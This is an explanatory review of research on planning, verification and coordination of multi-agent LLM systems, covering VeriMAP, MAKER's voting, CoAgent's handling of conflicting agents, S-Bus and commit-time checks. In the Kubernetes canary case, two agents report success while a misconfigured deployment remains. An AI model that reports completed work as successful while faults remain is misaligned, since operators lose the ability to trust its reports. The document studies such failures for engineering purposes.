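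*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriMAP, a system in which one model plans the work and a cheaper one carries it out. The planner writes a dependency graph and gives each subtask an instruction, named inputs and outputs, and a set of tests. Each value has its own name throughout the plan, so a later subtask can refer to exactly the one it needs. Some tests are short Python programs, and others are plain-English instructions for a judge model, such as checking that a summary mentions the criminal charges. A subtask must pass all its tests. The model that carries it out receives the instruction and the inputs, but not the user's original request.

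One of the test problems comes from a mathematics competition. It asks whether some real number *x* is never a solution of this equation, whatever value *a* takes:

(1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0

By the second subtask, the executing model had solved the equation for *a*:

*a* = −(*x*⁴ + *x*³ − 2*x*²) / (*x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4)

The denominator is zero at *x* = 2 and *x* = −2, so the model took both as answers, but only 2 is right. Substituting 2 into the original equation gives 16 = 0, which is false for every *a*, while substituting −2 gives 0 = 0, which is true for every *a*.

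The planner had given the third subtask the result of the first as an input, along with a Python test that checked which symbols remained in the algebra. The wrong answer failed this test. VeriMAP returned the error message to the executing model, which corrected its answer on the next attempt. After three failed attempts, the planner would have received a record of the failure and written a new plan, and the work would have restarted from the beginning. VeriMAP stops after five such rounds.

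Xu and colleagues also ran a version with a general judge, which checks only whether a result fits its instruction. The judge had nothing from the first subtask to compare with the answer, and it accepted −2. Arrows in a dependency graph therefore determine both the order of work and the evidence a checker gets, so a missing arrow can lead to a wrong verdict.

### Five sets of tasks

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs. The single agent is GPT-4.1. In the other columns, GPT-4.1 plans and the weaker GPT-4o-mini carries out the subtasks.

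| Tasks | Single agent | Plan without checks | Plan with general judge | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions across several news articles) | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 90.2 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 93.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programming) | 36.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 40.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8 | 57.2 | 87.0 | 93.6 |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 |

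GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of the school problems by itself, but only 57.2% when it worked through a stronger model's plan without checks. Splitting the problems introduced new errors, and much of the tests' benefit came from removing them.

VeriMAP beat the single agent by 9.8 points on the news questions, but by only 0.4 points on competition mathematics and three tasks out of 74 on BigCodeBench-Hard. The results also vary with the planner. With OpenAI's o3 as planner, VeriMAP beat a single o3 agent by 9.8 points on competition mathematics, but did 10 points worse than the general judge on the news questions. All these models are now old, and stronger ones may gain less. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model can already do a task well, writing a good plan for the task may be harder than doing it.

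### When one planner writes both the split and the test

In a 2025 version of the paper, Xu and colleagues report how often the tests were wrong. On the competition problems, the tests accepted a wrong answer in 55.4% of cases. VeriMAP got 58.8% of these tasks wrong, so if the 55.4% is a share of all tasks, which fits the other figures, almost every wrong answer had passed. This is partly a selection effect, because VeriMAP retries until a result passes, which leaves the errors its tests can't detect. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the tests were often too strict instead, and rejected a correct solution in 21.6% of cases.

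A test can't reveal a misunderstanding that its author shares. Suppose the bank's customer asks what she spent "from March to May", and the planner takes this to mean up to the start of May. It tells the subagent to add up her spending for March and April, and writes a test that the last transaction falls on or before 30 April. The subagent follows the instruction and the report passes. Neither the subagent nor a judge that sees only the subtask can notice the mistake, because neither has seen the customer's words.

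A designer could have a different model write the tests from the original request, without showing it the plan. If the test checks for transactions from May and the report has none, the mismatch reveals the ambiguity. This requires a second reading of the request, and it fails if both models misread it in the same way. It also doesn't help with changes to shared files or services, since VeriMAP's Python tests check only the inputs and outputs that the plan names.

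### Finding which subtask to repeat

When VeriMAP abandons a subtask, it replans everything, even if the fault lies in one earlier answer. *Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) aims to repair only what is broken. Like VeriMAP, it builds a dependency graph of agents with tests, but it sorts each failure into one of three types.

One of their examples is a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. One agent analyses the specification, another chooses a method, a third writes the code and a fourth checks it. Suppose the code also accepts two numbers whose distance equals the threshold:

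- The failure is local if the analyst pointed out that the distance must be strictly smaller and the coder ignored it. The coder tries again.
- It is upstream if the analyst never mentioned this. The analyst works again with feedback, and then the coder does.
- A structural failure is one that no existing agent could plausibly fix. The system then redraws that part of the graph.

Meta-Agent also checks the agents before they start work. Software confirms that each agent's code is well formed, and a model simulates the agent on sample inputs. In one trace, the first version of the analyst failed because it returned raw text instead of the separate fields that the next agents needed.

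With GPT-4o-mini, Meta-Agent averaged 82.7% on six benchmarks, compared with 80.3% for AFlow, an earlier system that designs workflows automatically. The gain was largest on competition mathematics, from 56.2% to 69.6%. Meta-Agent scored 4 points lower than AFlow on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several documents. On DROP, a reading test, removing verification from the construction phase lowered the score by 7.1 points, and removing planning lowered it by 3.5. The scores come from single runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. They also don't isolate the effect of sorting failures, so it's unclear how often the system repeats the right subtask.

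Sorting failures into local and upstream ones depends on an accurate graph, because Meta-Agent looks for an upstream cause among the subtasks that the failed one depends on. If the error came from a subtask with no recorded connection to the failed one, the failure will probably look local, and the system will repeat a subtask that didn't cause the error.

### Checking the graph for broken dependencies

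A plan can also connect the right steps in the wrong way. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plan that produces a poster image and a chart image, then passes each to the tool meant for the other. A judge that reads the steps one at a time will miss this swap.

Their verifier is a graph neural network, a model that passes information along the arrows of a graph. It has three layers, so its assessment of a step can depend on steps up to three arrows away. For each arrow it receives, among other things, a measure of whether the first tool produces the type of data that the next one accepts, and a count of how often the two tools appear together in correct plans. It returns a score for the whole plan, the risk that each step uses the wrong tool, and, for each arrow, the risk that something is missing between the two steps.

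Training such a network requires faulty plans with the faults marked, and few exist. Hao and colleagues therefore damaged correct plans by replacing a tool with a similar one, deleting steps or merging several steps into one. They kept the types matched so that the damage wasn't obvious. When a new plan scores too low, an LLM may replace tools or insert steps, but only where the network marked the plan as risky. The software keeps the changes only if the score rises.

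They tested this on four sets of 500 requests and counted a plan as correct only if it matched the reference plan exactly. The table shows the results for plans that GPT-4o wrote in one go.

| Tasks | No check (%) | GPT-4o reviews its own plan (%) | GNNVerifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflows of AI models | 34.2 | 31.2 | 43.8 |
| Multimedia editing | 49.6 | 48.4 | 58.6 |
| Everyday services | 72.8 | 48.2 | 78.8 |
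| UltraTool (a larger set of tools) | 36.8 | 30.8 | 42.8 |

Asking GPT-4o to review its own plans made them worse on all four sets. When Hao and colleagues replaced the graph network with one that passed no information along the arrows, accuracy on the AI workflows fell to 33.0%, slightly below that of unchecked plans. This is fairly direct evidence that a checker can't judge a dependency by looking only at the two subtasks it connects.

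The exact-match measure fails good plans that differ from the reference. It's also unclear how well the verifier handles the poster and the chart, because the damaged plans used in training have wrong tools and missing steps, not swapped inputs. The threshold for accepting a plan also needs care. Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) built 44,757 damaged versions of 4,973 correct workflows to study such scores, and they point out in *WorkflowPerturb* that a drop in a score often doesn't show how serious the damage is.

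### Adding up local checks

Suppose a plan has ten subtasks and each is right 99% of the time. If the errors are statistically independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

or about 90%. For 100 subtasks it is about 37%, and for 1,000 it is roughly 1 in 23,000.

Shared errors don't necessarily lower a plan's success rate. If ten subtasks each fail 1% of the time and always fail together, the whole plan is right 99% of the time. If no two ever fail in the same run, it is right 90% of the time, which is the lowest rate possible. A designer can therefore add up the error rates (ten times 1%) to get a safe estimate of the plan's failure rate without assuming independence.

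Shared errors do their damage when one model is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose each subtask is wrong 10% of the time, and a person corrects whatever a judge model rejects. If the judge misses a tenth of the errors, only 1% of the results are wrong in the end, and ten subtasks are all right about 90% of the time. But that tenth may come from a test on random mistakes. If the judge uses the same model as the worker and shares half of its misunderstandings, it will miss at least half of the errors, and the figure drops to 60% or less. If it shares all of them, the judge is useless and the figure is 35%. (This assumes that different subtasks still fail independently of one another.)

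The 99% also has to describe the subtask as it occurs in the plan. A subagent may write a correct report 99% of the time when its data are correct and hardly ever when they are not. For subtasks in a chain, the reliable formula multiplies conditional probabilities:

P(all right) = P(1st right) × P(2nd right, given that the 1st is) × …

This is always true, whether the errors are independent or not. The difficulty is in measuring the terms.

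### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, measured one of these terms carefully and then tested a very long chain of steps. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, uses a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position, which goes into the next prompt.

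MAKER makes these calls reliable by voting. It asks for the same move several times, until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*)

At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, which is about what the model achieved on short answers, a run without voting would almost certainly fail. The chance of getting every move right is about 35% with a required lead of two votes and 99.9% with a lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used. Their run contained no errors.

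The formula assumes that the votes on a move fail independently, which was not quite true. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the whole run. There were many more such moves when the software accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. MAKER therefore discards both kinds of answer and asks again. This is sensible because a long answer was usually a sign of muddled reasoning, and roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens (small chunks of text) was wrong. Discarding these answers reduced the shared errors but didn't eliminate them. Move 10,241 needed 18 votes because the model kept reading the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and took the bottom disk for the top one.

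The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. It could work out each move from the position of the disks and the last move. Each step has one right answer, so software can count votes by comparing text. An extra vote costs a little money but changes nothing in the world, unlike sending an email or issuing a card. Because the right moves are known in advance, the researchers could measure the error rate on a sample before paying for the full run. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test whether models can carry out a very long task, and it is a convincing test of that.

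MAKER's million subtasks form a single chain. Each move reads the position that the previous one wrote, so no subtask can run early. MAKER relies on independence between votes on the same move, not between subtasks, so it is less relevant to declared independence than it may look.

The subtasks also have to be tiny. Votes count together only if the answers match exactly, and long sequences of moves rarely match. Giving each call 1,000 moves instead of one would make the run more than 10,000 times as expensive, according to Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula with an error rate of 1% per move. For most work, somebody first has to work out how to divide the task into such small steps. In early experiments, a version of MAKER that also voted on how to divide the task solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies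 voting to more ordinary plans. Its system runs each subtask five times by default, compares the answers, and runs subtasks in parallel when they have no unfinished dependencies.

### When the dependency graph leaves out a shared choice

Yao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?*, object to the way such systems use their graphs. A subtask's parents, in this context, are the subtasks with an arrow into it. Agent systems usually assume that, once the parents' answers are known, the answers to other subtasks running at the same time provide no further information about this one. Statisticians call this conditional independence. If it holds, the probability of a complete set of answers is a simple product:

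P(*y*₁, …, *yₙ*) = P(*y*₁ | its parents' answers) × … × P(*yₙ* | its parents' answers)

and each subagent needs to see only what its parents produced. Yao and colleagues argue that this often fails in practice, because the system has no access to the true answers. It has only what earlier agents wrote, which may be wrong.

It may also be incomplete. Suppose an agent is comparing shops across Europe. The first subtask picks three companies, then one subagent adds up their sales and another counts their shops. Nobody has said whether Europe includes the United Kingdom, and only one of the subagents includes it. The subagents' footprints are disjoint and each answer is reasonable, so both will pass local tests. But the sales per shop in the final report will be wrong, because the subagents chose independently when the right choice for one depended on what the other had done.

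SeqCV, the method that Yao and colleagues propose, runs these subtasks in order instead of side by side and gives each one all the answers verified so far, whether or not the graph has an arrow between the subtasks. The second subagent would then see that the first had included the United Kingdom. After each short stretch of text, SeqCV also compares several different LLMs and keeps the text only if they consistently support it. Otherwise, it discards the text and divides the subtask further. On several reasoning and coordination tasks, SeqCV improved accuracy by up to 30% over existing agent systems.

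SeqCV gives up the time that parallel work saves. Yao and colleagues report that it still gets more useful work done than parallel systems because it doesn't have to correct the same misunderstanding repeatedly. That is plausible for subtasks whose results must be consistent in many ways, but it seems unlikely to hold for ten unrelated lookups, where a parallel run would have little to correct.

Working in sequence also loses much of the benefit of separate checking. The model doing the tenth subtask has to read nine earlier answers, and if the user changes the first answer, all nine later results must be checked again. A mistake that the checks miss carries into every later subtask. Using different models makes missed mistakes less likely, but models trained on similar text can agree on something false.

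One compromise between running all subtasks at once and running them in order is to run them in parallel, then judge each result in light of those already accepted. *NCV* (2025) describes a similar way to check a model's reasoning, in which a judge sees the problem and all the steps verified so far, then answers yes or no for the next step. A checker that judged subtasks this way would have a good chance of noticing the disagreement about the United Kingdom, and only one subtask would have to run again.

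Settling the question before the work splits takes even less effort. If the planner adds a subtask that defines "Europe" and draws arrows from it to both subagents, the two can safely run in parallel again. The planner can do this only if it detects that the word is ambiguous.

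## Dependencies nobody declared, and catching them during execution

A planner can define an ambiguous word before the work splits, but it can't declare a dependency that arises only once the agents are working. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured such a case in *CoAgent* on a live cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that runs an organisation's services across many machines. Each service has a deployment, which specifies the image (a packaged version of the program) to run and the number of copies.

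A faulty update had put three deployments (geo, profile and reservation) on the wrong image. One agent had to find and repair every affected deployment. At the same time, another agent was preparing a trial copy of geo, called a canary, that would later receive a small share of live traffic. This second agent had to read geo's current image and create a new deployment with the same image.

| Time | Event | Deployments on the wrong image afterwards |
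|---|---|---|
| Start | The repair agent lists all deployments and finds three to fix | geo, profile, reservation |
| 4.5 s | The release agent reads geo's image | geo, profile, reservation |
| 6.1 s | The release agent creates the canary with that image | geo, profile, reservation, canary |
| 8.2 s | The repair agent fixes the three deployments it found | canary |

Both agents reported success. The repair agent's closing check listed the canary, but the agent judged it outside the incident. No alarm went off because the canary was running zero copies. The fault would have appeared only at the next release, when customers' requests began to reach the canary.

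Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have avoided this. If the repair had come first, the canary would have copied the correct image. If the canary had come first, the repair agent would have found four faulty deployments and fixed them all.

### Keeping writes apart is not independence

The two agents wrote to different objects, so they meet Bernstein's condition on shared writes. They fail the other two conditions because the release agent read geo's image, which the repair agent wrote, and the repair agent read the list of deployments, to which the release agent added a deployment.

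Either overlap alone would have been harmless here, because it would have been consistent with running one agent after the other. The release agent read geo's image before the repair, as it would have if it had run first. But the repair agent read the list before the canary existed, which fits only if the repair agent ran first, so no order of the two agents is consistent with both reads.

A checker could easily miss the second overlap if the repair agent's footprint names only the three deployments it found, because the canary isn't among them. A search's result also depends on what it did not find, so the footprint has to include the whole list. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban et al., 2026) suggests treating an agent's search as what database researchers call a predicate read, which covers everything that matches a condition, including matches that don't exist yet.

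Keeping agents' writes separate is nevertheless a common way to coordinate them. Lyu and colleagues give the example of Claude Code's agent teams, in which agents are instructed to work on separate sets of files. The two agents on the cluster followed that rule and still went wrong.

*Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (Nakajima, 2026) illustrates the problem with three small components. One sends the signal "left ready", another sends "right ready", and neither declares any writes. The third starts when it receives "left ready" and records whether "right ready" has arrived. Only the third component writes that record, so a check for overlapping writes finds no conflict, but the record contains 0 or 1 depending on which signal the software processes first. Nakajima concludes that software must either reject components with incomplete declarations or monitor them closely enough to reveal the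 missing dependency.

### Why agents' reads are hard to declare

Agents read far more than they need. They search whole code repositories and list everything on a cluster before deciding what matters. A planner that declares all of these reads as a subtask's footprint makes that subtask conflict with almost every other. If it declares only the files it expects to matter, it will miss some.

The plan also changes as the agent works. Mraz and colleagues studied a change to the web framework Django that removed an outdated setting from a core component called Signal. One agent edited the component, then three others updated different parts of the code that used it. The three updates were separate in the plan, but two of the agents edited the same test file. One of the two also relied on a stored value that the first agent had deleted along with the setting. It had correctly waited for the first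 agent to finish, but an arrow in the plan shows only that one subtask comes after another, not what the earlier one removed.

A third difficulty is that a value stays in an agent's conversation after the agent has read it. The release agent in the canary case would have kept treating the wrong image as geo's current one until something made it check again. A checker can trace how an ordinary program uses each stored value, but any old value in a conversation may affect what the model does next.

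### Reconstructing what an agent read

If nobody can declare the reads in advance, software can try to record them. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) does this by placing a server between the agents and their shared data. The data are named pieces of text, each with a version number that goes up with each change. When an agent fetches a piece, S-Bus logs its name and version. When the agent submits its work, S-Bus compares the log with the current versions and rejects the work if any logged piece has changed. The agent must then fetch the new version and try again.

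In Khan's example, one agent writes a script to update a database after reading version 3 of a shared description, which lists the database as PostgreSQL. Another agent then changes the description to SQLite, creating version 4. When the first agent tries to save its script, S-Bus makes the save fail, and the agent rewrites the script. Otherwise, the agent would save a script for the wrong database and nobody would see an error.

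Khan tested this with four agents that each designed one part of a data system and read the other three parts. With rejection turned off, 590 of 639 saves relied on an outdated version, compared with none of 638 when it was on. The high rate comes mainly from the test's design, in which all four agents kept changing parts that the others were reading. Khan didn't measure whether designs based on outdated versions were any worse.

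The log doesn't record every use of a shared piece. In another experiment, 73.9% of the agents' references to shared pieces came without a fetch in the same step, because the model took the information from its conversation. Khan calls these hidden reads. The log still covers many of them through earlier fetches. If an agent fetches a piece at step 5 and uses it from memory at step 12, the log holds the version from step 5. Over whole sessions, the log contained 99.8% of the pieces that agents reported using.

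Khan puts the true figure below 70%, because a human reviewer found that agents had not really used 49% of the pieces they reported. This seems too pessimistic, because if only 0.2% of the reported pieces were missing from the log and agents had really used about half of those they reported, at most about 0.4% of the reported pieces they used were missing. The larger uncertainty is about pieces that agents used but did not report, and about information that reached them outside S-Bus, such as a message from another agent.

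Updating the log doesn't help unless the model also reconsiders its work. Khan tried software that spotted hidden reads and fetched the latest versions automatically. The log was then up to date, but the model had written its text from the old versions, and the results were as corrupt as they were without any protection.

S-Bus also suits only plans in which each agent writes its own piece. When several agents wrote to the same piece, S-Bus kept everything they wrote, including the contradictions. The final text contradicted itself in every trial, compared with 85.6% of trials when later saves overwrote earlier ones.

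### Serializability, locks and validation

Serializability is the usual standard for databases that run many operations at once, and the interrupted $100 deposit violated it. Lyu and colleagues apply it to agents' reads as well as to the final state, so both must match what they would have been if the agents had run one at a time in some order.

A checker can test a finished run by drawing a graph with one node per agent. It draws an arrow from agent 1 to agent 2 if any of these is true:

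- agent 2 read something that agent 1 had written
- agent 2 wrote to something after agent 1 had written to it
- agent 2 wrote to something that agent 1 had already read.

If the arrows form no loop, the run is serializable, and following the arrows gives a matching order. The canary run has two arrows of the third type, one in each direction, so it contains a loop. Databases usually rule out loops because loops are much easier to detect than wrong outcomes, but a run with a loop can still have a correct outcome, since two agents may happen to write the same value.

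Serializability allows any serial order, so the plan still has to declare the order when the task needs a particular one. For example, sending a new bank card before updating the address is serializable, but the card would go to the old address.

There are two standard ways to enforce serializability. The first is locking. An agent takes a shared lock on whatever it reads, so others can read it but not change it, and an exclusive lock on whatever it writes. In the usual version, two-phase locking, the agent keeps all its locks until it finishes. The second is validation at commit, or optimistic concurrency control. Agents work without locks and keep their changes in a private buffer. When an agent finishes, the software checks whether another agent has changed anything it read. If not, the software publishes the changes. Otherwise, it discards them and the agent starts again.

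Both methods work well for database operations that take milliseconds, but an agent may take minutes or hours. *Atomix* (2026), which adds transactions to agents' tools, notes that if an agent locks data only during each tool call, others can change the data while it plans its next step, but holding the locks for the whole workflow makes unrelated work wait.

When Lyu and colleagues repeated the canary case with locks, both agents began by reading widely. The release agent then couldn't add the canary to the list because the repair agent had locked it, and the repair agent couldn't change geo because the release agent had locked that. The software broke the deadlock by cancelling the release agent, which later restarted. The run took 53.1 seconds, slightly longer than the 50.2 seconds for running the agents in sequence. With validation, the release agent finished but failed the check, because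 it had read the state of the whole cluster and the repair agent had since changed three deployments. The release agent threw away about 32 seconds of work, and the run took 63.7 seconds.

Validation has another problem on a live system. An agent has to apply a change to a running cluster to see whether it works, so it can't test the change while keeping it in a private buffer.

### How CoAgent repairs a run while it continues

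CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues propose, relies on an ability that database programs lack. An LLM can often judge whether a change matters to its task and redo only the affected part. CoAgent sits between the agents and their tools and follows these steps:

1. **Fix the order.** Each agent gets a rank when it starts. The agents run at the same time, but the result should match running them in order of rank.
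2. **Filter the reads.** An agent sees changes by lower-ranked agents and its own, but not those by higher-ranked ones. CoAgent may serve the read from a saved copy or a recorded result. If neither is possible, it temporarily undoes the higher-ranked changes.
3. **Make changes immediately.** Agents don't wait for locks or keep their changes in a buffer.
4. **Notify later agents.** If an agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent adds a message with the new value to the second agent's conversation. That agent decides whether the change matters and repairs its own work if necessary.
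5. **Correct misplaced writes.** Suppose a higher-ranked agent has already changed an object when a lower-ranked agent's change arrives. If the later-ranked change would simply have overwritten the other, CoAgent records the late change but doesn't apply it. Otherwise it undoes the higher-ranked change, applies the late one and restores the proper order.

In the canary case, the repair agent ranked first. When it corrected geo's image, CoAgent notified the release agent, which reread the image and changed the canary with a single tool call. The repair took 6.4 seconds, and the rest of the release agent's work did not change. The whole run took 32.8 seconds, one second longer than without coordination.

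Notifications travel only from lower ranks to higher ones because two-way notifications might never stop. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 8. One agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and the other must set *y* to half of *x*. If they run at the same time, both values become 4. If each agent is then notified of the other's change, both values become 2, then 1, and so on. With one-way notification, the first agent leaves *x* at 4, and the second is notified of the change, sets *y* to 2 and stops, which gives the same result as running the agents in order.

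CoAgent must prepare to undo a change before making it, because the change may destroy the information needed to reverse it. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy. CoAgent holds back actions that can't be undone, such as making a payment or emailing an outsider, until every agent ranked earlier has finished. If the bank ran its subtasks this way and ranked the address update first, the card would have to wait for the update, just as it would with an arrow in the plan.

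CoAgent still depends on declarations, but they describe individual tools instead of whole subtasks. Someone has to state what each call reads and writes, and how to reverse it. This is much easier than predicting which calls an agent will make. But it rules out a general command line, because a typed command comes with no such declaration. CoAgent therefore has another agent, the ToolSmith, that inspects the system without changing it and builds suitable tools on request. Starting with none, the ToolSmith built 25 tools over 71 cluster tasks, half of them within the first 13 tasks. If it misstates what a tool reads or writes, CoAgent may fail to notify an agent that needs to know.

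### Ten workloads with built-in conflicts

Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on ten pairs of tasks, five from office work and five from running a cluster. They designed the second task in each pair to conflict with the first, and ran each pair ten times per method with the inexpensive model DeepSeek v4 flash. Speed and token use (the amount of text the model processes) are relative to running the two agents one after the other.

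| Method | Speed | Token cost | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5× | about the same | Only 13% of trials correct |
| Locking | 1.04× | higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Validation at commit | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | Agent misjudged a notification in 5% of trials |

Locking and validation made the results much more reliable but lost nearly all the benefit of working in parallel. CoAgent kept most of that benefit, and its success rate was within about 5% of that of sequential execution. In five of the 100 trials, an agent wrongly decided that a notification it had received didn't affect its task.

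These trials are a fair test of what happens when agents conflict, but they don't show how often conflicts occur in practice. If tasks rarely overlapped, locks would seldom block an agent and validation would seldom fail. Each trial also had only two agents. If a large run involved as much conflict as ten of these trials, and misjudgements were independent, it would finish without any misjudgements only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

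The 5% is also a gap in CoAgent's guarantee. Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that every run is equivalent to the order fixed at launch, but the proof assumes that notified agents always judge correctly. Locking doesn't require that assumption, so it may be the better choice when a mistake would do serious harm and a delay would not. A stronger model would probably misjudge less often, though Lyu and colleagues have not tested this.

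### Rechecking evidence, policy and authority

An agent's decision can become outdated even if nobody changes the database. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that orders supplies. It reads the stock level, checks the seller's certificate, looks up the spending policy and confirms that a manager has approved the purchase. While the agent is composing the order, the issuer may revoke the certificate or the manager may withdraw approval. A serializable database would still accept the order, because neither change is in its records.

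He and Yu propose a standard called cognitive serializability. Trusted software records every input the model receives, including documents, policies and permissions, and the order goes through only if all of them are still valid at the same moment. They must also stay valid until the database has saved the order, since a certificate could otherwise expire just after the check.

The software has to distinguish a document's content from its status. A certificate's text stays the same after it is revoked, so comparing the text won't detect the revocation. The record must include a separate claim that this is the seller's current certificate, and the software checks that claim with the issuer.

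This strict version rejects an order after any relevant change, even a harmless one. A weaker version allows inputs to change if a rule written in advance accepts the order when all the current values are checked together. Suppose the agent wants to place a $50,000 order, the company has already committed $20,000 and the limit is $100,000. If the commitments rise to $45,000, the total is $95,000 and the order is still acceptable. It is also acceptable if only the limit changes, to $80,000. If both change, the $95,000 total exceeds the $80,000 limit, but a checker that approved each change separately would miss this.

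In tests where 20% of transactions had a changed input, the strict version completed 80.1% of all transactions and the weaker one 92.8%. The checks added an average of 3.22 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to respond. Without these checks, a serializable database accepted the write in every run where someone had withdrawn the authority for it.

Setting up the checks takes the most work. Outside issuers have to promise that a certificate or permission won't change until the order is saved, and probably few offer this now. The guarantee also depends on recording every relevant input. He and Yu note that listing too many inputs is safe but can cause needless rejections, while a missing one may go unnoticed. Their software doesn't check for missing inputs, and it can't record what the model learned in training.

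### What to assume when nobody knows

All these systems need a rule for pairs of calls when it is unclear whether one depends on the other. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) turns records of past runs into reusable workflows. It makes a call wait for an earlier one only if the later call uses a value that no other source could have supplied. If the value might have come from elsewhere, such as the user's request, TraceCompiler marks the dependency as "suspected" and leaves the two calls unordered.

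This avoids mistaking an accidental order for a dependency. An agent may look up the weather and then a hotel in every recorded run, although neither lookup needs the other. El Yadouni and Li tested a simplified version of their rule on 15,775 known dependencies in computer-generated conversations about travel. The simplified rule found 94.3% of these dependencies, and 92.8% of those it reported were real. A baseline that assumes each call depends on the previous one found 90.8%, but only 58.4% of the dependencies it reported were real.

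The test was easier than real work because nearly every marked value in the data came from an earlier call. The rule only had to identify which call, and it mostly picked the most recent candidate. Even so, it missed 5.7% of the dependencies. If the misses were spread evenly, the rule would find every dependency in a ten-dependency workflow only about 56% of the time.

More basically, the rule follows only values that pass from one call to another. In the bank example, the tool that sends a card might take just the customer number and look up the address itself. That call would include nothing returned by the address update, so TraceCompiler's rule would let the two run in either order. It can also lose evidence of a change, because under the stricter of El Yadouni and Li's two ways of counting repeated calls, reading the same record again counts as noise even if somebody changed the record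 in between.

The opposite rule treats unknown access as a conflict, as Shanghooshabad's footprint test does. *SchedCheck* (2026), a tool for checking programs built from visual blocks, likewise treats any block whose behavior it can't model as conflicting with everything. This rule can cause unnecessary waiting, whereas TraceCompiler's can produce a wrong result.

*MuninAI* (2026), an agent system for research groups, defends running tasks in parallel by default. Of its 45 agents and tools, 11 carry a flag that makes them run one at a time. The paper argues that if a developer forgets this flag on a tool that changes data, the next test will show a duplicate or missing entry. If tools ran one at a time by default, forgetting to flag one as parallel would only slow the system down, with no error message to investigate.

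That is a reasonable argument for a small, well-tested set of tools, but it relies on errors being visible. The canary would have passed a test that looked for duplicate or missing entries. MuninAI also does not flag idempotent tools, those for which repeating a call has no further effect. Setting geo's image to the correct value is idempotent, yet it was one of the two changes that caused the trouble. Unknown tools should therefore wait by default if they might change anything, while tools known to be read-only can safely run together.

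*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) presents a program that orders two calls if one uses the other's result or if their declared footprints conflict. The first test would catch the dependency if a card tool takes the new address as an input. If the tool looks up the address itself, the second test would catch the dependency, provided the tool's footprint includes the address.

### Declaring in advance or detecting during the run

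Declaring footprints in advance lets a checker find conflicts before anyone acts. *PatchOptic for Shared-State LLM Workflows with Projected Views and Verified Structured Updates* (2026) compares the regions that each step may read and write before any step runs, and it counts a customer's record as overlapping with the name inside it. This works well for a task like the bank's, which uses a few known tools and where a mistake could send a card to a stranger. It also preserves the main benefit of independence, which is that subtasks can be checked separately.

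Detection during the run suits work like repairing the cluster, where an agent can't know what it will need to read until it starts investigating. It uses the agent's actual reads, so subtasks don't have to wait because of conflicts that never happen. But it comes too late for actions that nobody can undo, and it complicates separate checking. When the release agent changes its canary after a notification, the checker has to check the canary again. A run without conflicts is also weak evidence that the next run will have none, because the agents may read other things or act at different times.

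The two approaches work best together. A planner can declare the footprints it expects, and the software can compare them with what the agents read. If an agent reads something outside its footprint, the software can repeat the independence test for that subtask and hold back any irreversible action until the subtask passes. The footprint then doesn't have to include every file the agent might open.

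Detected conflicts can also improve the next plan. In the Django experiment, running subtasks in parallel with only the planned dependencies took about 40% less time than running them in sequence, but produced incorrect code. Mraz and colleagues returned the failed plan to the planner, which identified the missing dependencies and wrote a new plan. This one produced correct code and ran 1.23 times as fast as the sequential version, taking about 19% less time. Roughly half of the original time saving had therefore come from ignoring real dependencies. The experiment covered a single task with a human-written plan, and its tests exposed the failure. The canary run would have given a planner nothing to learn from, because both agents reported success.

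## Whether tools do only what they declare

Every footprint in a plan is based on someone's description of a tool. If the description of the bank's card tool omits the address the tool looks up, a checker will wrongly find A and B independent. FAOP's honest-footprint condition assumes there are no such omissions, but agents get many of their tools from outside suppliers, and often the only formal description of a tool's effects is a set of yes-or-no labels.

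### Labels that name nothing

The Model Context Protocol defines four of these labels. A read-only tool changes nothing. A destructive tool may delete or overwrite things, whereas a non-destructive one only adds them. An idempotent tool is safe to call again, and an open-world tool deals with outside parties. The defaults are cautious, so software should assume that an unlabelled tool changes things, may delete or overwrite them, is unsafe to repeat and deals with outside parties.

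Four of the bank's tools might have these labels:

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the address | no | yes | yes |
| Send a card | no | no | no |
| Look up the address | yes | no | yes |
| Compile a spending report | yes | no | yes |

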